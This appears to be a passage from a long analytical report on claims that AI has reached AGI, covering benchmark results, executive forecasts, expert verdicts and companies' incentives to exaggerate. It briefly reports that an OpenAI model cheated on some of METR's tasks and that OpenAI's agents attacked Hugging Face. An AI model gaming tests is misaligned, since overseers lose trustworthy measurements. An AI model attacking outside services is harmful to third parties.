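In the first round, in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons. By April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

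The Charter requires a system to *outperform* people, so a tie is not enough, and GPT-5.5's result is less decisive than it first appears. OpenAI did not separate wins from ties for GPT-5.5, but *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives separate figures for the earlier GPT-5.2. One version won 50% of comparisons and tied 21%, and another won 60% and tied 14%. If GPT-5.5's share of ties was in the same range, it won outright in 64% to 71% of comparisons, which is still clearly above half.

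The test's coverage is a bigger problem. Its 44 occupations account for less than a third of the more than $10 trillion that US workers earn each year. A model that wins at these jobs would probably be good at other desk jobs, but somebody would have to test that. The score also weights every task equally, regardless of how much the occupation earns.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval leaves out manual labour, communication with other people and software that only one company uses. Each prompt also gives the model all the background it needs, whereas in a real job, finding out what the client wants can be much of the work. The models did worse when the researchers gave them less context. GDPval therefore provides little evidence about whether a model is "highly autonomous".

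A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. A model that writes the better contract 85 times in 100 might leave out a vital clause in some of the other 15, so a law firm would have to read every contract before sending it. The preferences are uncertain too, because two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 71% of the time. Some experts could probably also guess which work came from a machine, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

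Despite these weaknesses, the result is substantial. By the spring of 2026, when OpenAI's best model was given a clear description of an office task, experts usually judged its work at least as good as an experienced professional's.

### The score that OpenAI stopped publishing

TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* called it odd that OpenAI's launch page for Astra left out GDPval, since Brockman was presenting the model as the dawn of AGI. OpenAI had already stopped reporting the score before Astra. Its *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, reports only GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's model scored 1,748 points on it, slightly behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1,760. In February that version used an AI judge to compare models with one another, without any human work, so it could rank models but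 not show whether any of them outperformed people. April's 84.9% appears to be OpenAI's last published score with a human comparison, and none seems to have come out for November's GPT-6.2 Astra either.

A bad result is an unlikely explanation, because Astra did much better than its predecessor on other professional tests, such as AutomationBench, where it scored 41.4%, up from 18.1%. The time grading takes is a more plausible reason. In the original study, OpenAI sampled each model three times on each of the 220 tasks and had three experts grade every answer, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model took about as many hours as a full-time employee works in a year. OpenAI also had little left to learn from the test about the best models once they were winning or tying five times in six.

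The launch page reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows in 55 fields. OpenAI gives no human score for comparison, so the page doesn't show whether Astra outperforms the people who do this work. An outsider could test that on the 220 GDPval tasks, whose instructions and files are public, but would have to pay for expert graders and probably for new human work to compare with Astra's.

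### Projects that a client would accept

GPT-5.5, which won or tied 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, completed only 6.3% of the projects in another test of paid work.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already completed them for clients. The projects include product animations, floor plans, data analysis and music. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and must deliver everything the freelancer did. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result and whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

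The best agent in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates these results to July 2026 and gives 16.1% for Fable 5, so the organisers may have corrected the score slightly since. Google's only listed model, the older Gemini 3 Pro, scored 1.25%. The list does not include Astra, Gemini 4 or any of Microsoft's own models. Scores were rising fast, so today's best models would probably do noticeably better.

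Some of the increase came from changes to the harness. The first agents had only an hour per project, while those tested in July had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that gave criticism until it approved the work or the money ran out. The early scores were therefore lower than the models could have achieved, so the rise to 15.8% exaggerates how much the models improved.

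The failures are often easy for a professional to spot. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. Fable 5 produced a much better engagement ring than earlier models, but the prongs were badly designed.

AI judges also miss such faults, because finding them requires opening the files in the right program and inspecting them. The organisers built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so a company relying on such a judge could correctly report that its new model was better than the old one while badly exaggerating how close it came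 to matching a professional.

### Two tests, one model

The gap between 84.9% and 6.3% probably comes mainly from the different kinds of work the two tests cover. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval mostly involves research and writing, whereas the Remote Labor Index is weighted towards images, video and sound, because evaluators must be able to judge the results in a web browser. Neither is a fair sample of the economy. The Index excludes back-end programming, which AI does well, but also projects that involve talking to the client, which would probably be harder for an agent.

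The wage calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose all paid work resembled one test or the other, and let *x* be the share of wages paid for work like GDPval's. Counting ties as successes, GPT-5.5 would pass the Charter's test if:

0.849*x* + 0.063(1 − *x*) > 0.5

This requires *x* to be more than about 56%. The real share must be well below that if physical work counts, since GDPval contains none. If only desk work counts, the share could be higher, and whether it exceeds 56% would depend on how much of an office worker's day is spent on tasks that someone else has already clearly defined.

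Weighting projects by price could also change the Index's result. Half of its projects cost $200 or less, but the average is $633, so the expensive ones account for most of the money. An agent that completed only the cheaper half would have an automation rate of 50% but earn at most about a sixth of the total. Mazeika and colleagues defined a "dollars earned" measure for this reason, and it is closer to the Charter's wording than the headline automation rate is.

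An agent that usually fails can still save people time. Suppose a freelancer lets Fable 5 try each project first, spends two hours checking the result, and does the project from scratch if it isn't good enough. An average project takes 29 hours, so a 15.8% success rate saves 4.6 hours per project on average. After the two hours of checking, the freelancer gains 2.6 hours, worth about $57 at the projects' average pay of about $22 an hour. But the organisers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, so the freelancer could easily lose money. A cheaper or slightly better model would make this arrangement profitable long before AI outperformed freelancers at most projects.

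### How long a task can be

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR summarises AI models' ability by the length of the tasks they can do. METR pays skilled programmers to do many of the tasks and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The "50% time horizon" is the human time at which the curve puts the agent's chance of success at 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours. An agent that succeeds usually finishes much sooner.

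Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the results from METR's data file as of October 2026. The 50% horizon was about 5.7 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and about 6.4 hours for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the longest, at about 17.4 hours. METR estimates that the longest horizons have been doubling roughly every four months.

The horizons are much shorter if the agent has to be reliable. At an 80% success rate, Mythos Preview's horizon falls to 3.1 hours and GPT-5.4's to 54 minutes. METR's curve has the form:

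chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Mythos Preview's two horizons imply that *b* is about 0.8. If the curve held up to a 99% success rate, the model would reach that rate only on tasks that take a person at most three or four minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The true 99% horizon may be quite different, but an employer who wants to stop checking an agent's work needs a figure of this kind.

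METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a day of anyone's job. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a contractor in the first week, who works more slowly than a colleague who knows the code. AI agents also do worse on messier tasks and when people judge their work as a whole.

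Project length may not be the right measure outside software. On the Remote Labor Index, the models' success rate did not fall as projects got longer. The models still could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music by ear, but they took only minutes to finish digital art that would take a professional hours.

Even for software, METR's test has not kept up with the models, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person at least eight hours. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

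Another problem is that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some attempts. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. The lowest is the most useful to employers, because they need a program that does what the customer asked for, not just one that passes its tests. As of early October, METR's file had no horizon for Astra.

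### What the economy shows

Output per hour of work is not rising very fast, as it should be if AI outperformed people at most paid work and employers were using it widely. In November 2026, the economist Jason Furman judged that the productivity gains from AI were "debatable and not large". Annual growth remains far below the 5% to 10% that Nadella set as a test.

One would expect small gains if AI helps with only part of people's work. If workers use it for tasks that take up 10% of their hours, and finish those tasks in 20% less time, they save 2% of their hours. Spread over four years, that saving would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which often changes by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

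Slow adoption could also explain small gains. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because firms had to reorganise and regulators had to adapt.

Altman gave a similar explanation in an August interview, which Huxiu's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026) summarises in Chinese. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, he expected it to transform the software industry at once. It did not, and he blamed the economy's enormous inertia, since people keep buying from the same companies and working in the same way. He said he too still copies and pastes by hand and deals with email as he always has, despite having OpenAI's best tools.

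Altman's example also supports the view that AI's shortcomings delay its use. According to Huxiu, he thought he had not changed his habits because the product was not yet good enough to change them for him. He also said that AI knew too little about his work to be as useful as he wanted. Those are missing abilities, or at least missing features, so an outsider who saw only that Altman still does his own email could not tell how much of the delay in using AI was due to habit.

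### Slow adoption or missing ability?

The two explanations predict different things, and some of the differences would be fairly easy to observe.

| What to look at | If adoption is slow | If ability is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI for everything they can | They pull far ahead of similar firms | Their lead is small |
| A long period without better models | Productivity keeps rising as firms reorganise | Gains level off |
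| Jobs in which a person must approve the AI's work | The person almost never changes it | The person often corrects it |
| Freelance markets, where clients can switch quickly | Prices collapse once a few clients discover AI | Prices hold up for most projects |

The available evidence points to both slow adoption and limited ability. GDPval suggests that the models can already produce clearly described office documents, so slow adoption could explain a good deal for that kind of work. Ability was the limit on complete freelance projects in July, because a client who switched to the best available agent would have rejected about five deliveries in six.

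AI companies' own use of their tools is also useful evidence, since they know the tools well and have strong reasons to use them. OpenAI reported in April that more than 85% of its staff used Codex, its programming tool, every week, and that it had helped the finance team review 24,771 tax forms two weeks faster than the year before. At Google DeepMind, most code changes still needed a person's help in the autumn. Since habit is unlikely to be holding these companies back, this suggests that the models were not ready to do the work alone.

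Comparisons between firms can mislead, because those that adopt AI early may be better run anyway. An employer could avoid this problem with a randomised trial that assigns each of several hundred real tasks to an employee without AI, an employee with AI, or the AI alone. Graders who did not know how each task was done would compare the quality, and the employer would record the time and cost, including any later corrections. The employees with AI might well do best, which would make it a valuable tool, but the Charter's definition depends on whether the AI alone outperforms employees working without it.

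## Forecasts and expert judgement

Anyone can check a dated forecast by waiting, whereas a workplace trial takes money and expert graders. The table gives scores, as of December 5, 2026, for the main predictions by executives of the three companies.

| Prediction | Made | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: GPT-4 would transform the software industry at once (as he recalled in 2026) | 2023 | 2023 | Missed, by his own account |
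| Hassabis: "very capable, very general systems in the next few years" | May 2023 | About 2026 | Too vague to score |
| Altman: "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" | September 2025 | 2030 | Met early, at least in mathematics |
| Altman: AI does "30% to 40% of the tasks that happen in the economy today" | September 2025 | "The not very distant future" | Too vague to score |
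| Altman: "an intern-level AI research assistant" | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Altman: "a legitimate AI researcher" | October 2025 | March 2028 | Not yet due |
| Suleyman: medical superintelligence "in the next few years" | November 2025 | No date | Too vague to score |
| Suleyman: cheap, abundant renewable energy and storage | November 2025 | Before 2040 | Not yet due, and no threshold |
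| Suleyman: most professional tasks at a computer "fully automated by an AI" | February 2026 | February to August 2027 | Not yet due |
| Altman: an internal system that "can be called AGI" (translated) | August 2026 | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| Hassabis: AGI in two to three years | October 2026 | October 2028 to October 2029 | Not yet due |

Only three of the eleven predictions have a result so far. For two of them, the evidence comes from the person or company that made the prediction.

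### The research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). When asked when AGI would happen, he replied that he would rather reach the 2028 goal and "define what that means" than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI" (TechRadar, *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, 2025). Favouring the research goal over a definition of AGI was sensible, since people can recognise a working research assistant more easily than AGI.

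On September 6, 2026, three days after the Astra launch, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

The most quoted figure from the announcement is weak evidence for this. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output per human day. But OpenAI measured how long its agents ran, in eight-hour units, not what they produced, so an agent that spends eight hours on an experiment that yields nothing useful still adds a full workday to the total.

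OpenAI also measured how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, which is much more relevant. The success rate generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. An AI system judged the results, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is compatible with "under human direction", since human interns need help too, but four to eight hours is well short of "a few days".

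OpenAI probably met this forecast, because the definition is modest. But OpenAI also wrote the definition, chose the measurements and judged the result. An outside group could check the claim by having the agents repeat a random sample of assignments that recently took OpenAI's researchers several days.

The 2028 goal is much harder. Kahn describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. In August, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and people set the research priorities. OpenAI reports "strong progress", but describes the automated researcher only as one that can "work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment", which a good intern arguably does already. Unless OpenAI publishes a stricter definition before March 2028, it could declare success without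 having built what Kahn describes.

OpenAI could also miss the date for reasons unrelated to ability. It paused some training for two weeks in the summer after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

### Hassabis's moving date

Hassabis gave his latest forecast to Ben Cohen of the Wall Street Journal, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026). "It's soon," he said. "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

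Cheng writes that Hassabis had long put AGI at least five to ten years away, and shortened this to three to five years at the start of 2026. His other reported estimates vary. The Paper's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026) reports that in April he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years, and in June he said three to five years, give or take one. In May he told Axios that it could take four years or even less. Kanchwala notes that other outlets reported longer estimates from February, and says that exactly how his forecast changed is disputed.

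Some of the change comes from the passing of time. Three to five years from June 2026 is mid-2029 to mid-2031, while two to three years from October is late 2028 to late 2029. Hassabis's earliest date is therefore about eight months earlier than before, and his latest about twenty months earlier.

His forecast may have hardly changed over a longer period. In an interview before 2026, he said that AGI was "probably three to five years away". If he said this in 2025, he meant 2028 to 2030, which is close to his current forecast. His estimates seem to have moved later and then earlier again, so they are poor evidence that progress is steadily beating his expectations.

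His forecast of "very capable, very general systems", reported by Fortune (2023), was very unlikely to fail. Later that year, researchers at his laboratory classed existing chatbots as general AI, though only at the lowest level. His new forecast is riskier because it is about AGI, which he defines strictly. It can be checked against that definition in late 2029.

### Eighteen months for office work

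In February 2026 Suleyman spoke to the Financial Times about the tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. He predicted that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, according to The Straits Times' *A meeting a day keeps the robots away* (2026).

The headline of Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, turned Suleyman's forecast into one about "all white-collar work". In June he objected on a podcast that "I said 'tasks'", as quoted in CXM World's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction*. He had said "tasks", and the distinction matters because a lawyer's job can survive even if software drafts the contracts. Somebody still has to win clients and take responsibility for the advice.

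But Suleyman also seems to have narrowed his prediction. In February he predicted human-level performance on "most, if not all" professional tasks. By June he was talking about mundane tasks, according to Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*. The February version is the one to score, because a forecaster who can revise a prediction halfway through will rarely be wrong.

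When Suleyman spoke, lawyers and accountants were mainly trying AI on narrow jobs such as document review, with marginal gains in productivity, according to a 2025 survey that Angelo cites. The tools have since improved a great deal. Epoch AI tested leading models on work its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In February, AI had failed every task that one Epoch researcher gave it, though the tasks and the scoring were different.

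The graders gave points for parts of each task, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI could take over 65% of the tasks. A model could score 65% on each of ten tasks without any of them being "fully automated", because a person might still have to finish all ten.

Sarah O'Connor's column in The Straits Times, published almost a year before the August 2027 deadline, called the prediction "profoundly incorrect yet also quite useful", because it shows how little people appreciate what other people's jobs involve. Suleyman may still be right if he meant that AI could do most of these tasks, since scores are rising fast, but he will almost certainly be wrong if he meant that firms will have handed the tasks over by then, because most firms change their working methods more slowly than that.

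### Predictions that were too bold or too cautious

Altman has admitted that he was too bold about GPT-4. "We've all been too ambitious on timelines," he told the podcaster David Senra in August 2026. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports that he was responding to a prediction by Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, that every business would be "up for grabs" in 2026. Altman thought this was true of many software businesses but not of all businesses. He blamed the economy's inertia and "mostly a product failure", meaning nobody had yet designed a product that changed how people use computers.

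The admission is useful but hard to apply to his other forecasts, because he did not name any OpenAI prediction he now considers wrong or offer new dates. He was also talking about how fast AI changes the economy, so the admission is compatible with his expectation, days later, that OpenAI would have an internal AGI system by the end of the year.

Altman has been too cautious about AI's abilities at least once. In September 2025 he said he would be "very surprised" if, by 2030, no model could do things that people cannot, according to Fortune (2025). Less than fifteen months later, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. In the same interview he said he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30% to 40% of the economy's tasks, but that statement can't be scored because he didn't predict it would happen.

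Sceptics have made bad forecasts too. Altman told Senra that in about 2005 a professor said deep learning, the method behind today's models, certainly would not work and was the surest way to ruin a career. He also recalled that in 2015 most people thought nothing like AGI could arrive within ten years, according to Huxiu's summary. Altman chose these examples from memory, and they reflect well on him, so they do not show how often sceptics are wrong. ARC Prize's forecast that models would need far more moves than people in its games is a better example, because ARC Prize published it before the result.

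### What outside forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them to predict METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with an 80% success rate. The best model's time horizon was then 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

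METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, while the survey was still open, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The model had nearly reached the experts' figure with more than seven months to go. The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected one by 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 requires about 1.4 doublings, which would take less than six months at METR's estimated rate of one doubling every four months, although METR may not have enough long tasks to confirm an eight-hour horizon.

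The same people expect AGI much later than the companies do. Their median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, but both figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median member of each group gave that only an 80% chance. Among experts, the forecast was:

| If AGI arrives this century, chance that it comes by | Conditional chance | Overall chance (× 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
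| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The last column is approximate because it combines medians from two questions. It gives the late 2050s as the time when AGI becomes more likely than not, well after the headline date of 2050.

The milestone is also much broader than most of the companies' definitions. A commercially available system would have to beat 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would not qualify if it edited films badly. The definition in OpenAI's Charter covers only "most economically valuable work", although it does not exclude physical work. The survey also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after somebody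 builds it.

These differences explain much of the gap between the panel and OpenAI, but less of the gap between the panel and Hassabis. His definition is also strict, yet he expects AGI by the end of 2029, while the experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. Most of that gap looks like a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The panel's low forecast for software is a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel does. But AI has advanced fastest in software, and the milestone depends on the field where it advances slowest. The panel also answered before Astra and the autumn's mathematical proofs.

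Hassabis knows more than most of the panel about unreleased models, but he has a laboratory to promote. Superforecasters have less inside knowledge but a stronger reason to be accurate, because their reputations depend on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also include industry leaders, so that group is not entirely disinterested.

### Outside verdicts on Astra

Outside experts disagreed about Astra for different reasons, and better evidence would settle only some of the disagreements.

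| Person | Verdict | Main reason | Dispute about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Walsh | Doubts that it is AGI | Expects it to fail at trivial tasks | Mostly facts |
| Rebecca Johnson | Does not believe it is AGI | No stable definition or measure | Definitions |
| Gary Marcus | Impressed but undecided | Needs to see more | Facts |
| Ben Goertzel | Not AGI yet | It lacks a creative spark | Both |
| Joscha Bach | Today's AI is not AGI | It needs too much data and computing power | Definitions |
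| Jensen Huang | "AGI has arrived" | Gave none in his post | Definitions |

Walsh told Information Age that he would be "amazed" if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He objected that ARC-AGI-3 tests only "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", and ARC Prize itself declined to call Astra AGI. Walsh's standard is close to Hassabis's, so the two could settle any disagreement by testing the model. If a long search found no simple task that Astra fails, Walsh would have good reason to change his mind.

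Test results alone would not persuade Johnson, who described "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". She would first have to accept that the tests measure general intelligence.

In *On Progress Toward AGI*, forum user gleem quotes the first reaction of Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and well-known critic of AI hype. Marcus said that Astra looks "pretty impressive" and that several reports suggest "a genuine advance". He was especially pleased that Astra builds symbolic world models, explicit descriptions of objects and the rules they follow, and called the result "extraordinarily vindicating". He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs such models, so he gains if people credit them for Astra's success.

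Goertzel's complaint is partly factual, because researchers could test Astra's creativity, but whether AGI requires creativity is a question of definition. Bach complained to Musser that current systems use vast amounts of computing power for "even the simplest query". Nobody disputes that language models are trained on far more text than people read, but people disagree about whether this matters. Bach's ideal system would also learn better than a person from far less text, which is a demanding standard for human-level intelligence because no human could meet it.

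Huang's standard is much lower. Cheng reports that when a podcaster asked Huang how many years away AGI was, he said he thought it was now. He added that thousands of AI agents had no chance of building a company like Nvidia by themselves. The two remarks are consistent if AGI means roughly the abilities of an ordinary person, because hardly any people could build Nvidia either. Google's Agüera y Arcas goes further and thinks AGI came with the first language models.

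Huang has the clearest financial stake, because Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and profits when customers believe that more computing power leads to AGI. Goertzel has spent decades on AGI research, so he also has an incentive to believe that OpenAI has not reached AGI first. Walsh and Johnson work at universities and have no obvious commercial stake. But Walsh gave his opinion within four days of a launch that reached most users gradually. Of the six, only Goertzel mentioned using Astra.

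## Incentives that shape the message

OpenAI would gain far more than any outside expert if people believed that AGI had arrived. It needs to sell shares, pay for data centres, attract customers and staff, and influence the laws that will govern it. But some of these aims also give the company reasons to say less than it knows.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and silence

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make, nobody can verify it, and the speaker cares how listeners respond. Suppose one company has built AGI and another has not, but each would raise more money if investors thought it had. Both will claim to have built it, so investors learn nothing from either claim.

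Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing, but usually only in broad terms, so even a fairly honest speaker may have to be vague. A company might want investors to think its models are slightly better than they are. If it rated them 70 out of 100, investors would assume it had added a few points, and the company, expecting this, would add a few more. Investors could not trust an exact number, but they could trust a choice between "good" and "poor", because a company that wants to exaggerate only slightly would not call poor models good.

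A costly signal is an action worth taking only if the speaker's claim is true, or at least if the speaker believes it. Wen and Guo (2026) apply this idea to AI in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*. They argue that exaggerating an ability costs far less than building it, so weak firms can easily imitate what strong ones say. Training a very large model is harder to imitate. An OpenAI researcher, quoted by Siegler, said that Astra was the company's largest training run and the first to use more than 100,000 graphics processors at its site in Texas. That is good evidence that OpenAI expected a valuable model, but weaker evidence that it expected AGI, since a very good programming tool might also repay the cost.

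Companies also choose which test results to publish. They can withhold bad ones because investors cannot tell a bad score from a test that was never run or a result kept private because it would help a rival. This also makes a missing score, such as Astra's on GDPval, hard to interpret. Without these other reasons for silence, all but the worst-scoring company would in theory publish. Suppose three companies privately score 90, 60 and 30 on the same test. If none of them publishes, investors assume that each scored the average of 60, so the company with 90 publishes. Investors then assume that the other two averaged 45, so the company with 60 publishes too, and only the company with 30 stays silent.

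### When a milestone claim pays

Suppose a company is deciding whether to claim that it has built AGI. A precisely defined claim improves its funding terms by $2 billion, but outsiders may check the claim, and if they refute it, the company loses $5 billion through lawsuits and lost trust. A vaguer claim, such as "we are entering the AGI era", brings in less money but is much harder to refute. All the figures in the table are invented.

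| | Precise claim, true | Precise claim, false | Vague claim, true or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding gain | $2 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Chance that a check goes against the company | 10% | 60% | 5% |
| Penalty if it does | $5 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Average result | +$1.5 billion | −$1 billion | +$0.9 billion |

A company that knows whether it has AGI has an easy choice. If it does, it should make the precise claim, and if it doesn't, it should make the vague one. Most companies would be unsure. If *q* is the company's own estimate of the chance that the precise claim is true, the average result of making it, in billions of dollars, is:

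1.5*q* − 1(1 − *q*) = 2.5*q* − 1

If the only alternative were silence, the company would make the precise claim whenever *q* was above 40%. If it could also make the vague claim, it would make the precise one only when *q* was above 76%. A company that was 70% sure it had built AGI would therefore choose the vague claim, and so would a company that was sure it had not. Listeners could not tell these two companies apart, though they could infer that neither was nearly certain it had built AGI.

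Companies that make vague claims about AGI can draw on existing disagreement over what the term means. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, sorted the existing definitions into types and found that they rest on incompatible values and assumptions. If an agreed definition raised the chance of a failed check to 50% for a company without AGI, that company would gain nothing on average from the vague claim.

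### Raising money and paying for computing

A company that is raising money has a reason to make bold claims about its future. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI was considering delaying its first public sale of shares until 2027 because Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that in September, the month of Brockman's "AGI era" briefing, OpenAI planned to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. The briefing's timing is consistent with this incentive, but OpenAI raises money so often that almost any announcement would fall close to a funding round.

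If OpenAI raised $20 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion instead of $1.25 trillion, its existing shareholders would keep about an extra 0.17% of the company, worth roughly $2 billion.

If Brockman's remarks were meant to impress investors, they did not work very well. OpenAI cut its target to at most $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after interest fell short. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, says that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion by the start of December and that one financial adviser said no wealthy client was interested. Nobody knows how the round would have gone without the talk of AGI. Investors had also just seen Anthropic go public at $1.5 trillion, well below the $2 trillion first expected.

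Google and Microsoft can pay for much of their AI work from the profits of other businesses, so this pressure should affect them less. As one would expect, neither company has declared AGI. But Microsoft was subject to the AGI clause for years, and Hassabis uses a strict definition, so the comparison is only weak evidence of the pressure's effect.

Wen and Guo tested the link between money and exaggeration on a much larger group, non-financial companies listed in mainland China between 2018 and mid-2025. They scored each company's talk about AI by multiplying how often its financial reports used AI keywords by an AI model's rating of how exaggerated its investor slides were. They measured action by patents, AI assets on the balance sheet and pay for technical staff. They found that talk did not predict later action, and that the gap between the two was wider among companies that struggled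 to get finance. Shares in companies with high talk scores did unusually well for three to six months after the disclosure, then worse than expected over the next six.

The study suggests that a need for money makes companies talk more boldly about AI, and that investors reward this at first. It provides little evidence about whether OpenAI's technology is real, because most of the companies studied probably use AI rather than develop leading models, and OpenAI clearly invests heavily in AI.

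OpenAI needs money largely to pay for computing. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* puts OpenAI's planned computing spending in 2026 at $50 billion, against revenue of about $25 billion, and its spending commitments through 2030 at close to $1 trillion. Current products cannot justify commitments of that size, so OpenAI has to persuade investors and lenders that much more valuable systems are coming. It is therefore likely to make many forecasts and to stress that progress depends on scale. Its suppliers, including Nvidia, benefit from the same message.

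Because OpenAI spends far more than it earns, its spending on data centres reflects its investors' beliefs as well as its executives'. Spending by established technology companies is a better signal of their own expectations. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) cites an economic model by Wachter and Wachter, who argue that high AI investment by the big US technology companies, together with industry forecasts, implies an expectation of fast economic growth. The model also implies great uncertainty about that growth. A company can reasonably spend billions on a project it thinks will probably fail if success would be valuable enough.

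### Customers, researchers and rivals

Customers can try a product and cancel it, so a company that wants their money has reason to describe what the product does now. That should lead to specific claims and comparisons with rivals, like those on OpenAI's launch page for Astra. Consumers get simpler language. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, quotes a 2025 OpenAI pitch that compares using its model to chatting with a "helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence". The pitch describes the level of the model's answers without claiming that it can do everything a person can. Companies also have reason not to oversell, because a customer who has heard that AGI is here will be more annoyed when the product fails at an errand. Siegler complained on launch day that his computer still could not arrange his mother's journey home from the airport.

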